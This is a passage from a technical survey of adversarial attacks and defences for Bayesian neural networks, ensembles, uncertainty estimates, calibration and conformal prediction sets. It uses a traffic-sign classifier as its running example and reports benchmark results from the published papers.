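$$\bigl\langle \nabla_x L(x,w)\bigr\rangle_{p(w\mid\mathcal{D})} = 0$$

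The angle brackets stand for the average over the posterior, and $x$ is any typical image on the data manifold. Each network in the average may still have a large gradient and be easy to fool.

The argument depends on where real images lie among all possible images. If photographs had only two pixels, and the second pixel had the same value in every real one, all possible photographs would form a plane but the real ones would lie on a line. A wide enough network with unlimited training data can reach zero loss at every point on that line. Moving along the line then leaves the loss unchanged, so any remaining gradient must point away from it. If real photographs filled the whole plane, the loss would be zero everywhere, and the attack would have no gradient to follow.

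The training data do not determine how a network responds to changes in the second pixel. Let $d$ be such a change, and suppose that a positive score means "30". Network A gives the score $x_1+3d$ and network B gives $x_1-3d$, so they agree on every real photograph, where $d=0$. For a photograph with $x_1=0.5$, raising the second pixel by 0.2 lowers B's score to −0.1 and changes its answer. Lowering the pixel by 0.2 does the same to A. The average of the two scores is $x_1$, which the second pixel doesn't affect.

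Carbone and colleagues showed that every network that fits the data perfectly has a counterpart with the same outputs on real images and the opposite gradient in directions leading away from them. If the prior gives both networks the same weight, so does the posterior, and these gradients cancel.

Counterparts may not cancel completely. If the posterior gave A 60% of the weight and B 40%, the average score would still change by 0.6 for each unit of $d$. *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2022) calls full cancellation a conjecture of the 2020 paper and proves it for data on a flat surface, such as a line or a plane. The proof relies on the fact that an infinitely wide Bayesian network behaves like a Gaussian process, which predicts from a new image's similarity to each training image. This similarity depends on dot products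 of pixel values, so if all real images lie on a flat surface, a tiny step at right angles to it leaves the similarities and the average prediction unchanged. The proof works for any amount of training data, but the gradient along the surface still vanishes only if the loss there is close to zero.

### Which conditions real networks violate

| Condition | What the proofs assume | Real image classifiers |
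|---|---|---|
| Data surface | fewer dimensions than the image has pixel values, and smooth; flat in the 2022 proof | probably fewer dimensions, but curved |
| Width | infinitely many units | 512 or 1,024 units per layer in the main networks of Carbone and colleagues |
| Data | unlimited in the 2020 argument, giving zero loss on the whole surface | 60,000 training images, and errors on about 5% of test digits |
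| Prior | no preference among networks that fit equally well in the 2020 argument; independent Gaussians on the weights in the 2022 proof | usually a Gaussian, which fits the 2022 proof but favours small weights |
| Posterior | exact | a limited number of samples, often from an approximation |

No real network meets the conditions on width, unlimited data and the exact posterior. Carbone and colleagues acknowledge this and add that there is no rigorous way to measure how close a given network comes to meeting them. Bortolussi and colleagues expect the cancellation to hold approximately on curved surfaces, because the training images nearest to a new image usually matter most and a small patch of a curved surface is almost flat.

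Bortolussi and colleagues found evidence for the mechanism in a case designed to fit the theory. They trained small networks on points along a straight line in a plane and measured the gradient at right angles to the line. As width increased from 16 to 512 units, the average gradient fell from 0.056 to 0.013 for one set of Bayesian networks trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, and from 0.434 to 0.123 for ordinary networks. The Bayesian networks had much smaller gradients at every size.

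Adversarial examples could exist even if the gradients cancelled perfectly. Under the theorem, the average gradient is zero on the data surface, but it can be nonzero slightly off the surface. PGD starts from a random point near the original image, so it may have a gradient to follow. Carbone and colleagues point out that imperfect cancellation is also a weak defence against FGSM, which uses only the gradient's sign and can therefore take a full-size step even when the remaining gradient is tiny.

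### From 97% to 2%

Carbone and colleagues tested the prediction on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They attacked 500 images, averaging gradients over 250 samples of the weights, and ran PGD for 15 steps. On digits, they reported robust accuracy under PGD of 97.0% for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and 93.8% for variational inference.

In three of the four tests by Carbone and colleagues, random changes caused more errors than PGD changes of the same size. For the digit network trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, accuracy was 85.0% under random changes and 97.0% under PGD. They took this as evidence that the gradients had vanished, but a faulty attack would produce the same pattern.

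Feng and colleagues examined the published code, corrected the attack and obtained very different results on digits:

| Method | Evaluation | No attack | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | reported | – | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | corrected | 95.9% | 11.6% | 2.19% |
| Variational inference | reported | – | 93.6% | 93.8% |
| Variational inference | corrected | 97.4% | 51.5% | 0.07% |

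The two evaluations may also differ in the perturbation budget. Carbone and colleagues state a budget of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, while Feng and colleagues give 0.3, which is the default in the published attack code. The corrected PGD attack also took 40 steps instead of 15. Some of the drop may therefore come from a stronger attack and not from the corrections, although the errors are clear from the code.

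One error was that the attack code averaged the gradients of the sampled networks' separate losses, although the Bayesian network's prediction depends on the average of their predicted probabilities. Suppose a sign reader averages two sampled networks, and an attack has already lowered the correct class to 1% in one of them, while the other still gives it 90%. The average is 45.5%, and the attacker can reduce it much further only by lowering the second network's probability. Averaging the gradients of the two losses gives the first network, which is already fooled, about ten times as much weight as the second. Using the gradient of the loss of the average prediction instead gives the second network about nine times as much weight as the first. Both gradients vanish in the theorem's ideal limit, where all the sampled networks agree on the image, but for real networks the choice makes a large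 difference.

The code also applied softmax twice, the same mistake that weakened the attack in the cats-and-dogs test. With ten digit classes, a second softmax turns a probability of 100% into 23%, so the attack follows the gradient of a distorted loss.

The remaining problem was numerical, because the networks produced very large scores before the softmax. If one class leads by 200, for example, the probability of the other is about $10^{-87}$, which rounds to zero in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. The gradient then becomes exactly zero, and the attack leaves the image unchanged. Feng and colleagues divided the scores by 100 while computing the attack, which would reduce the lead to 2 and restore a usable gradient. They then tested the resulting images on the unscaled networks. A zero gradient can therefore come from rounding as well as from the cancellation in the theorem, and high accuracy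 under attack doesn't show which occurred.

Feng and colleagues found related problems in the testing of a 2021 method by Jiaru Zhang and colleagues, which adds a training penalty to make Bayesian networks more robust. The attack targeted one randomly chosen set of weights instead of the average prediction. It also used a PGD step size of 10,000 on images whose pixel values run from 0 to 1, so each step moved to the edge of the perturbation budget. With a budget of 0.3, correcting these problems reduced accuracy on digits from 25.3% to 8.6% under FGSM and from 3.6% to 0.04% under PGD.

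Some newer work still uses tests of this kind. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) compares priors on tabular breast cancer data by applying FGSM to each of 100 sampled networks and combining the outcomes. This measures how easily the individual networks fail, but an attack on the average prediction could give a different result.

### Comparison with ordinary networks

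Feng and colleagues also trained their own Bayesian and ordinary networks and attacked the average prediction. The budgets were 0.3 for digits, 0.1 for clothing and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. The table shows robust accuracy for a small convolutional network on digits and clothing, and for ResNet-18, a larger network, on CIFAR-10:

| Method | Digits, FGSM | Digits, PGD | Clothing, PGD | CIFAR-10, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
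| Ordinary network | 37.2% | 1.1% | 8.0% | 4.7% |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 21.4% | 0.6% | 6.7% | – |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 10.2% | 0.5% | 5.4% | 4.2% |
| Variational inference | 2.6% | 0.6% | 5.5% | 5.3% |
| Function-space variational inference | 41.9% | 0.6% | 5.5% | 5.2% |

The Bayesian networks had no meaningful advantage under PGD, and on digits and clothing the ordinary network did slightly better than all of them. These budgets are large enough to defeat almost any network without adversarial training, which could hide a small benefit, so Feng and colleagues also tried smaller ones. The results varied considerably with the random seed and training settings, but the Bayesian networks still had no marked advantage. In 2021, Arno Blaas had also found no difference between ordinary networks and Bayesian ones trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

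Bortolussi and colleagues report a large advantage for Bayesian networks at a budget of 0.1. On digits under PGD, their ordinary network resisted the attack on 33.4% of images, the one trained with variational inference on 50.8% and the one trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on 86.4%. But as they describe it, the attack still averages the gradients of the separate losses. This weakens the attack on the Bayesian networks but not on the ordinary one, so the comparison favours the Bayesian networks. They also found the Bayesian networks more robust to ZOO, an attack that estimates the gradient from small changes in the network's output. ZOO doesn't need access to the weights, but its estimate can also be poor when the output hardly changes.

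Feng and colleagues accept the theorem's analysis of the infinite limit but reject the claim that experiments on real networks confirm it. They could test Hamiltonian Monte Carlo only on a small network, so a much larger network with accurate posterior samples might still be more robust.

### Why ensemble members share weaknesses

A deep ensemble also averages several networks, but its usual training does not make their gradients cancel. The members normally have the same design and learn from the same images, so they tend to rely on similar features. According to *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* (2019), the changes that fool one network occupy a large, connected region around an image, and the regions of different networks overlap. An attacker who finds a change in the overlap fools several members at once.

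*TREND* (2020) points out that an image that fools most members of a voting ensemble fools the ensemble. Suppose three sign readers vote, and an attack computed on one of them fools that one every time and each of the others 80% of the time, independently. The attack then fools the majority 96% of the time. If it fooled each of the others only 10% of the time, it would fool the majority 19% of the time. *TREND* therefore selects networks between which attacks transfer poorly, and the resulting ensembles were more robust. The attacker can also choose which member to compute the attack on, and *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) points out that attacks computed on one member may transfer better than those computed on another.

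Training each ensemble member on a different random resample of the data is unlikely to help much. Carbone and colleagues expect this defence to fail because it makes the networks differ along the data surface, whereas the attack moves inputs away from that surface.

Several methods therefore train the members to differ in ways that matter to an attacker. *Learning from Peers* (2025) summarises the best-known ones. Adaptive Diversity Promoting (ADP) encourages the members to give different probabilities to all but the most likely class. Gradient Alignment Loss (GAL) is designed to shrink the overlap between the members' vulnerable regions. DVERGE identifies the fragile features that each member relies on and uses them to diversify the members' weaknesses. Transferability Reduced Smooth (TRS) smooths the members. It also makes their loss gradients less similar, as *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture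 Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) notes too.

These methods can considerably reduce how well attacks transfer between ensemble members. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (2019) introduced ADP and reported that attacks on CIFAR-10 images transferred much less between members after diversity training, whether or not the attacker aimed for a particular wrong label.

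An ensemble can be as easy to attack as any one of its members even if attacks don't transfer between them. Suppose one linear traffic-sign classifier uses only the left half of the image and another uses only the right half. Each has a logit of 2 and absolute weights that add up to 50, so an attacker must change the pixels by 0.04 to overturn either answer. An attack on the left half has no effect on the right-hand classifier. If only the change per pixel is limited, however, the attacker can alter both halves at once, and a change of 0.04 everywhere reduces the average logit to zero. If the Euclidean length of the change were limited instead, the attacker would need a change about 1.4 times as long as for one member. For complete protection, the members' gradients would have to oppose each other on the same pixels, as they do in the theorem for Bayesian networks.

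Experiments also show that low transfer is not enough. *Improving Ensemble Robustness by Collaboratively Promoting and Demoting Adversarial Robustness* (2020) examined ensembles of two networks on CIFAR-10. Its own ensemble was more robust than the ones it was compared with, even though most of the successful attacks on it fooled both members. It did better because an attack had to fool both members to succeed, and when an attack failed, both usually gave the right answer.

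Making the individual members of an ensemble more robust can make attacks transfer more easily between them. In *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025) found this effect when limiting how steeply each network's output can change. The proposed remedy, LOTOS, trains corresponding layers of different members to respond most strongly to different directions in their input.

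Diversity training has not replaced adversarial training as a defence against strong attacks. In 2020, Florian Tramèr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to circumvent thirteen published defences, including ADP. Feng and colleagues write that only robustness from adversarial training has withstood years of testing at the usual perturbation budgets. Some recent methods, including *Learning from Peers*, therefore train ensembles on adversarial examples as well.

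Varying only the weights may also give an ensemble too little diversity. *AdROD* (2026), a study of object detection for automated driving, combined networks with different weights and also transformed their inputs in different ways. Adding the transformations reduced the attack success rate by an average of 26.3 percentage points compared with varying only the weights. The transformations also made detection less accurate on images without an attack, and *AdROD* tried to correct this by changing how the system combines the members' detections.

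### Including the attacker in the model

Feng and colleagues do not rule out Bayesian defences that anticipate attacks. They object that earlier attempts replaced the training images with adversarial ones and added a term to the training objective, so the result no longer approximated the posterior of the original model. In *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) agree that ordinary Bayesian networks are vulnerable and respond to this objection by making the attack part of the probability model.

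Their model describes the attacker by a distribution $p(x'\mid x,w)$, which gives the probability that the attacker turns the clean image $x$ into $x'$ when the network has weights $w$. A designer who doesn't know which attack to expect can spread the probability over several attacks and budgets. The training procedure then looks for a distribution $q$ over the weights that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim q}\left[\sum_i \mathbb{E}_{x_i'\sim p(\cdot\mid x_i,w)}\bigl[\ln p(y_i\mid x_i',w)\bigr]\right] - \mathrm{KL}\bigl(q\,\|\,p(w)\bigr)$$

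For each training image, the computer samples weights from $q$, samples an attacked version of the image and rewards a high probability for the correct label. The last term keeps $q$ close to the prior $p(w)$. Standard adversarial training is the special case with a single setting of the weights and an attacker who always makes the same worst-case change. After training, a prediction takes no longer than with any other Bayesian network.

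Arce and colleagues also propose a defence that is applied after ordinary training. It treats each incoming image as possibly altered and considers which clean images the attacker could have started from. The simplest version uses the training images as candidates and averages the network's predictions for them, giving more weight to images that are more likely to have led to the observed one. An adaptive version also gives more weight to the sampled networks that best explain the observed image. Both versions must keep the whole training set available and compare every new image with it, which would be impractical for a camera in a car.

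They tested the defences on handwritten digits with a Bayesian convolutional network trained by variational inference. The attacks limited the Euclidean length of the change to 2, and PGD took 50 steps:

| Training or defence | No attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network, no defence | 96% | 6% |
| Standard adversarial training, one-step attacks | 87% | 14% |
| One-step attacks with random noise | 96% | 67% |
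| Mixture of several random attacks | 97% | 70% |
| Attacks from a second neural network | 96% | 60% |
| Inferring the clean image, adaptive version | 89% | 81% |

Standard adversarial training, training on one-step attacks with noise, and training on attacks from a second network all used equal shares of clean and attacked images. Training without clean images reduced accuracy on clean digits to 84% for one-step attacks with noise and to 59% for attacks from a second network.

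Adding noise to the one-step attack raised accuracy under PGD from 14% to 67%, which supports training against a range of attacks. But standard training with one-step attacks is a weak baseline, since it can leave a network vulnerable to PGD. The comparison therefore does not show that the new method beats stronger forms of adversarial training.

The method also worked for predicting numbers. On a dataset of wine quality scores, PGD increased the undefended network's typical error from 0.75 to 15.2. After training with attacks from a second network, the error rose only from 0.79 to 0.90. On a dataset of building energy efficiency, PGD increased the undefended network's error from 2.3 to 8.6. After training on the mixture of attacks, the error rose only from 2.3 to 2.9.

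These are all small problems. The wine and energy datasets are tables of measurements, and the only images are small pictures of digits and, in a test of selective prediction, clothing. Feng and colleagues note that many defences that work on digits fail on harder images. Arce and colleagues did not test colour photographs or traffic signs.

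## Can an attacker change the uncertainty estimate itself?

An attacker can raise a network's confidence in its wrong predictions and lower it in correct ones without changing any predicted label. This can require smaller changes to the image than ordinary attacks do. Defenses with mathematical guarantees can limit the damage when the attacker can make only small changes, but they make the model's answers less specific, and many need far more computation.

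### Who the attacks harm

An under-confidence attack can make the sign reader pass correctly read signs to the driver, who may then learn to ignore the prompts. After an over-confidence attack, the car may act on a misread sign without prompting the driver. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) classifies under-confidence attacks as a threat to a system's availability and over-confidence attacks as a threat to its integrity. In one of its examples, a doctor uses uncertainty to decide which computer-drawn tumour outlines to inspect closely, so an attack that raises the uncertainty gives the doctor needless work.

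Monitoring accuracy doesn't reveal an attack that changes a model's confidence but leaves its predicted labels the same. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) gives the example of a lender that grants loans only where its model is most confident of repayment. An attacker who raises the model's confidence in applicants who will default could bankrupt the lender while the model's error rate looks normal. The attack also needs a smaller perturbation than one that changes labels, because the input doesn't have to cross a decision boundary and even a partial shift in confidence does some damage.

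### Reversing a model's ranking

Galil and El-Yaniv's attack lowers the confidence of correct predictions and raises that of wrong ones, without changing any predicted label. It computes the gradient of the confidence with respect to the image and alters the image in one FGSM-style step. If the step would change the predicted label, the attack halves the step and tries again, up to 15 times. The attacker needs the true label of each image and either full access to the target network or both a substitute network and the target's predicted labels.

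They tested it on the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet. The table gives the area under the risk-coverage curve, which is the average error rate over all coverage levels, for an attacker with full access. Budgets are on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1:

| Model | Accuracy, attacked or not | No attack | Budget 0.0005 | Budget 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 76.0% | 0.070 | 0.269 | 0.555 |
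| EfficientNetB0 | 77.7% | 0.069 | 0.292 | 0.553 |
| Ensemble of five ResNet50 | 77.6% | 0.064 | 0.155 | 0.523 |
| Ensemble of ten ResNet50 | 77.8% | 0.063 | 0.134 | 0.511 |

EfficientNetB0 misclassifies 22.3% of the photographs, so ranking its answers at random would give an area of 0.223. The worst possible ranking, with every mistake above every correct answer, would give 0.558. The attack reached 0.553. If a user had accepted only the 20% of answers with the highest confidence, almost all of them would have been wrong.

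The larger budget equals 1.3 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255, and the attack on EfficientNetB0 used only about half of it on average. The smaller budget is about an eighth of a step. Saving the picture as an ordinary image file would round away a change that small, so the results in the smaller-budget column apply only to an attacker who can alter the input values just before they enter the network.

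For the ensemble of five, the area rose about eightfold, from 0.064 to 0.523. Averaging more networks helped at the smaller budget, where the ensemble of ten had half the area of the single ResNet50. Galil and El-Yaniv found little difference at the larger budget.

Without access to the target models' weights, they computed the gradient on ten ResNet50 networks and applied the resulting changes to other models. EfficientNetB0 then had an area of 0.185 at a budget of 0.005 and 0.301 at 0.05. The second figure is worse than a random ranking, but 0.05 is a much larger change, about 13 steps out of 255.

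The attacker doesn't have to know which uncertainty measure the system uses. For a network that ranked its answers by the entropy of 30 dropout passes, attacking that entropy directly raised the area from 0.094 to 0.588, while attacking the softmax confidence of one pass without dropout raised it to 0.623. This indirect attack also did more damage when the network measured epistemic uncertainty by the variance between passes. Galil and El-Yaniv suspect that softmax lets the attacker change the distance to the decision boundary more directly.

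SelectiveNet, a network with a separate output that determines whether it answers, was also vulnerable. In one version trained on CIFAR-10, an attack with a budget of 0.005 raised the error rate among accepted images from 0.67% to 8.29%.

Attacks on many inputs are harder because the attacker needs the true labels. An attacker can't easily find out which of ten thousand loan applicants will default, although another accurate model could provide good guesses. The requirement hardly matters for traffic signs, because anyone can read them.

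### Lowering uncertainty whatever the label

Ledda and colleagues don't require the label to stay the same. Their over-confidence attack looks for the change that minimises the reported uncertainty $U$:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} U(x+\delta)$$

The attacker needs full access to the network but no true labels. Maximising $U$ instead of minimising it gives an under-confidence attack, which the paper defines but does not test.

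One version of the attack directly reduces the variance between dropout passes or ensemble members. A second version pushes all the passes towards the class that already has the highest average probability. The second usually worked better, because passes that all predict one class with high confidence have both low variance and low entropy. Neither version reduced accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. For the dropout networks, each attack took 150 PGD steps with 30 passes per step, or 4,500 passes per image. This is feasible on stored images but slow for live video.

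Lowering uncertainty is harmful when the network is wrong or the input is unfamiliar, but not in itself when the answer is correct. Ledda and colleagues therefore also mixed 600 CIFAR-10 images with 900 from CIFAR-100, whose classes the networks had not learned, and attacked the CIFAR-100 images to lower their uncertainty. As the allowed change grew towards 8 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale, the networks began to reject the familiar images before the unfamiliar ones, much as in the tests by Feng and colleagues.

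Ledda and colleagues call ensembles the least robust of the methods they tested. At a budget of 8, the attacks cut the variance of a five-network ensemble to around $10^{-6}$, compared with $10^{-4}$ for networks trained with dropout. Galil and El-Yaniv describe ensembles as more resilient, but they compared them with a single network of the same design rather than with dropout, so the two findings are compatible. An ensemble's networks also stay the same on every pass, whereas dropout switches off different units each time, which may explain part of the difference between the two methods.

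Single-pass methods are even easier to attack. Ledda and colleagues tested Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification (DUQ), which measures how far an image's internal features lie from the nearest class centre. Moving the features towards any centre both makes the prediction firmer and lowers the uncertainty, so the attacker doesn't have to choose between the two. Small changes quickly spoiled DUQ's ability to reject unfamiliar images.

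They also attacked semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns a class to every pixel. Uncertainty is normally high along the edges of objects, where the predicted class changes abruptly. Minimising the variance lowered uncertainty overall, but less at the edges. Pushing every pixel towards the most common class in the picture, usually the background, worked better. With a budget of 2 on the 0 to 255 scale, this lowered both kinds of uncertainty across the image. However, it did so by removing the object from the network's output, so it is also an attack on the prediction. The evidence is two example photographs, without average figures.

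### Skewing the calibration

Calibration attacks change a model's confidence so that it no longer matches its accuracy. Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024) tested four kinds in *Calibration Attacks*, all of which keep the predicted label. An under-confidence attack narrows the gap in probability between the predicted class and the next most likely one, and an over-confidence attack raises the predicted class's probability towards 100%. A maximum miscalibration attack makes correct predictions under-confident and wrong ones over-confident, so it needs the true labels. A random confidence attack moves the confidence for each image towards a randomly chosen value.

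Their main attacks needed no access to the weights. They built them on Square Attack, which changes random square patches of the image and keeps each change that brings the goal closer. The attacker has to see the probabilities that the network returns, not only its labels. With a budget of 0.05 and at most 1,000 attempts per image, they attacked 500 test photographs from each dataset. These are the results for a ResNet-50 that reads German traffic signs with 97.2% accuracy:

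| Attack | Average confidence | Expected calibration error | Median number of queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 0.019 | – |
| Under-confidence | 59.1% | 0.396 | 103 |
| Over-confidence | 99.8% | 0.029 | 1 |
| Maximum miscalibration | 59.7% | 0.419 | 102 |
| Random confidence | 59.9% | 0.399 | 105 |

With an average confidence of 59.1%, a sign reader that required 90% would reject at least a third of the signs, and probably many more.

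The calibration error in the table understates the effect of the over-confidence attack. The network was already close to 100% confident about most signs, so the attack could raise its confidence only slightly. Even if the network reported 100% for every sign, the calibration error would be only 0.028, the fraction of signs it misclassifies. Those mistakes are about 14 of the 500 photographs, and they are the ones a driver should have checked.

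Lowering confidence also takes fewer queries than raising it. For signs classified with about 90% confidence, Obadinma and colleagues needed a median of 8 queries to lower confidence by ten percentage points and 63 to raise it by as much. The softmax function may explain the difference. With two classes, lowering confidence from 90% to 80% requires shrinking the gap between the class scores by 0.8, while raising it from 90% to 99% requires widening the gap by 2.4.

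Detectors built for ordinary attacks often did worse on under-confidence and over-confidence attacks. For example, SpectralDefense separated ordinary Square Attack images from clean traffic signs with an AUROC of 0.991, but this fell to 0.830 for the under-confidence version and 0.504, about chance, for the over-confidence version. When the attacks used PGD instead, the corresponding values were 0.994, 0.948 and 0.990, so how well these attacks evade the detector depends on the attacker's search method.

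Temperature scaling helped little against the maximum miscalibration attack on traffic signs, leaving a calibration error of 0.396. Obadinma and colleagues proposed compression scaling, which maps low confidences into a narrower, higher range and reduced the error to 0.097. It relies on the classifier being right most of the time. Also, if an attack moves mistakes to the top when images are ranked by confidence, a rescaling that preserves the ranking leaves them there.

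*Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (Emde, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar effect on ImageNet when the attacker has full access to the network. The strongest attack lowers the probability of the true class as far as possible without changing the predicted label. With a perturbation budget of 2 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale, it raised a ResNet50's calibration error from 0.037 to 0.472 with no loss of accuracy.

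### Choosing a Bayesian model's prediction

An attacker can also try to choose the shape of a Bayesian model's whole predictive distribution. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, who also proposed the Bayesian defence described in the previous section, developed two attacks. One moves a single quantity, such as the mean prediction, towards a chosen value. The other moves the whole distribution towards a target distribution $\pi_A$:

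$$\min_{\|x'-x\|_2\le\varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi_A(y)\,\|\,p(y\mid x',\mathcal{D})\bigr)$$

Both attacks assume that the attacker knows the model and can draw samples from its posterior, but neither needs the true answer. The second attack is harder to compute because its gradient contains a ratio of two averages over the posterior, and estimating both averages from small samples gives a biased result. Arce and colleagues therefore combine estimates from samples of different sizes so that the bias cancels on average.

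The second attack was tested on a small Bayesian network that predicts wine quality from chemical measurements. The aim was to double the original mean and quadruple the variance. For one wine, the predicted probability of a quality score above 7.5 rose from nearly zero to more than 90%.

The classification test used handwritten digits, which the network had been trained on, and pictures of letters, which were new to it. Changes with a Euclidean length of 0.5, equivalent to about 5 steps out of 255 in each pixel, raised the entropy on digits so much that it was almost useless for telling digits from letters. Lowering the entropy on letters was harder, but changes of the same size nearly removed the difference between the two groups in that case too. The network had only two layers of ten units, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a modern image classifier.

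In a linear model with fixed noise, the aleatoric part of the variance is the same for every input, so an under-confidence attack can raise only the epistemic part. Arce and colleagues trained such a model on ten examples and tried to quadruple the variance of a prediction. For a point among the training data, a budget of 1 was too small, because the attack had to move the input well away from the data before the variance grew. A steering network with a learned variance output lacks this protection, because an attacker can raise that output directly.

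Attacks often worked with only partial knowledge. On the wine data, an attacker who did not know the network's design came about as close to a target mean as one with full access. With only the seven most informative of the eleven measurements, the attack missed the target by 0.43 at a budget of 0.5, and with the seven least informative, it missed by 1.36.

### Prediction sets that allow for an attack

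The guarantee of conformal prediction fails under attack, because attacked images are not interchangeable with those used for calibration. In the earlier example, the set included every class with a probability of at least 4%, so it included "80", at 4.7%. If the speed limit is really 80, the prediction of "30" is wrong, but the set "30 or 80" still contains the right answer. An attacker only has to lower the probability of "80" to just under 4% to remove it from the set. The set then contains only "30", so the wrong prediction looks certain.

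*One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) shows that ordinary conformal prediction sets lose coverage on CIFAR-10 under PGD attacks.

The remedy is to work out how far an attack could move the score and to enlarge the set accordingly. Gendler, Weng and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction*, did this with randomised smoothing, which averages a network's results over many copies of the image with added random noise. If $s(x,y)$ is the usual score, 1 minus the probability of class $y$, the smoothed score is

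$$\tilde s(x,y) = \Phi^{-1}\Bigl(\mathbb{E}_{\Delta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\bigl[s(x+\Delta,y)\bigr]\Bigr)$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A change of Euclidean length $\varepsilon$ can move $\tilde s$ by at most $\varepsilon/\sigma$, whatever attack produced it. If 90% of correct classes score at most $q$ on clean images, at least 90% score at most $q+\varepsilon/\sigma$ on attacked ones. Raising the threshold by $\varepsilon/\sigma$ therefore restores the guarantee.

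Allowing for attacks makes the set larger. Suppose the sign reader's three probabilities are averages over noisy copies with $\sigma=0.5$. Without allowing for attacks, the set again includes classes with at least 4%. An attack budget of 0.25 lowers this threshold to 1.2%, so the set includes the stop sign, at 1.7%, as well as "30" and "80". A budget of 1, or about 5 steps out of 255 in each value of a small colour image, lowers the threshold to 0.009%. With a full list of road signs, the set could then include most of them. More noise would allow a larger budget for the same set size, but it also makes the image harder to classify.

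The formula uses an exact average, which a computer can only estimate from a sample. According to Massena, Andéol and colleagues (*Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, 2025), Gendler and colleagues did not correct for the sampling error, so their guarantee does not strictly hold for the sets that a computer produces. Yan, Romano and Weng (*Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency*, 2024) added this correction and a way to shrink the sets again.

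Later work has cut the computation sharply. Earlier smoothing methods needed about 10,000 noisy copies per image to keep the sets acceptably small, according to *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2025). If each pass takes 10 milliseconds and the passes run one after another, that is 100 seconds per image. The paper's own method produces smaller sets with far fewer copies, for example 150 on CIFAR-10, which would take 1.5 seconds. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* reduces the number of copies to one.

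Massena and colleagues avoid sampling by using networks with a known Lipschitz bound $L$ on the score. Subtracting $L\varepsilon$ from each score gives the lowest value it could have had before the attack, and the prediction set includes every class whose lowest value is within the threshold. The method takes almost no more time than ordinary conformal prediction, even on ImageNet, and gave smaller sets than earlier methods. But the designer has to build the network with a tight bound from the start. Formal verification also avoids sampling, but the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of units and layers, which restricts it to small and medium-sized networks.

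A designer who wants to keep small sets can instead calculate how far an attack could lower coverage. Suppose 9,000 of 10,000 labelled photographs have a correct-class score within the threshold, and 7,800 of them would stay within it even if the score rose by $L\varepsilon$. Coverage under any attack that raises scores by no more than this amount is then at least about 78%, minus a margin for sampling error. Massena and colleagues derived a bound of this kind that holds for all attack budgets at once. They also found a mistake in an earlier version by Gendler and colleagues, and corrected it with photographs that were not used for calibration.

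Another approach is to calibrate on attacked images. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) gives conditions under which coverage stays within a chosen tolerance even if the real attack is stronger or weaker than the one used in calibration. This is simpler than bounding every possible change, but the designer has to guess roughly what attacks to expect.

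The training method can affect the size of prediction sets as much as the allowance for attacks does. In *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025), sets for clean CIFAR-100 images contained the correct class about 90% of the time under several training methods. The average set had 8 or 9 of the 100 classes with some of these methods and 74 with another.

All these guarantees concern whether the set contains the right answer and don't limit its size, so an attacker can still enlarge the sets until they are useless. This is a form of under-confidence attack, and robust sets make it easier because they are larger to begin with.

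### Bounding the calibration error

Certified calibration limits both kinds of attack because it bounds confidence from above and below. Emde and colleagues start from smoothed classifiers that guarantee, for each image, that no change within a given Euclidean radius can alter the label or move the confidence below a lower limit $l$ or above an upper limit $u$.

Their exact result concerns the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and 1 for a correct prediction or 0 for a wrong one. Since the labels can't change, an attacker raises the score most by pushing the confidence down to $l$ for every correct prediction and up to $u$ for every wrong one. Suppose the sign reader is right about one sign with 90% confidence, which an attack can only move between 70% and 97%, and wrong about another with 60% confidence, which an attack can only move between 40% and 80%. The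 clean score is $(0.1^2+0.6^2)/2$, or 0.185. Under attack it can't exceed $(0.3^2+0.8^2)/2$, or 0.365.

The expected calibration error is harder to bound, because it averages predictions within bins. If a correct answer with 70% confidence and a wrong one with 80% fall into the same bin, their errors partly cancel, so the attack that is worst for the Brier score may not be worst for the calibration error. Emde and colleagues search numerically for the worst combination of confidences and bins. The search takes minutes but may miss the true maximum, so its result is an estimate and not a proven limit.

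The smoothing behind the guarantees takes much longer. It used 100,000 noisy copies of each image, which would take about 17 minutes at 10 milliseconds per copy. A designer can run it once on a test set, but it is too slow for a car to run on every camera image.

On CIFAR-10, the limits are useful only for very small changes. The table shows results for smoothed networks that had already gone through adversarial training, and for the same networks after further training on attacks against their calibration. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the networks provably classify correctly within the radius:

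| Euclidean radius | Certified accuracy | Estimated worst calibration error | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83–86% | 0.109 | 0.100 |
| 0.2 | 74–78% | 0.278 | 0.271 |
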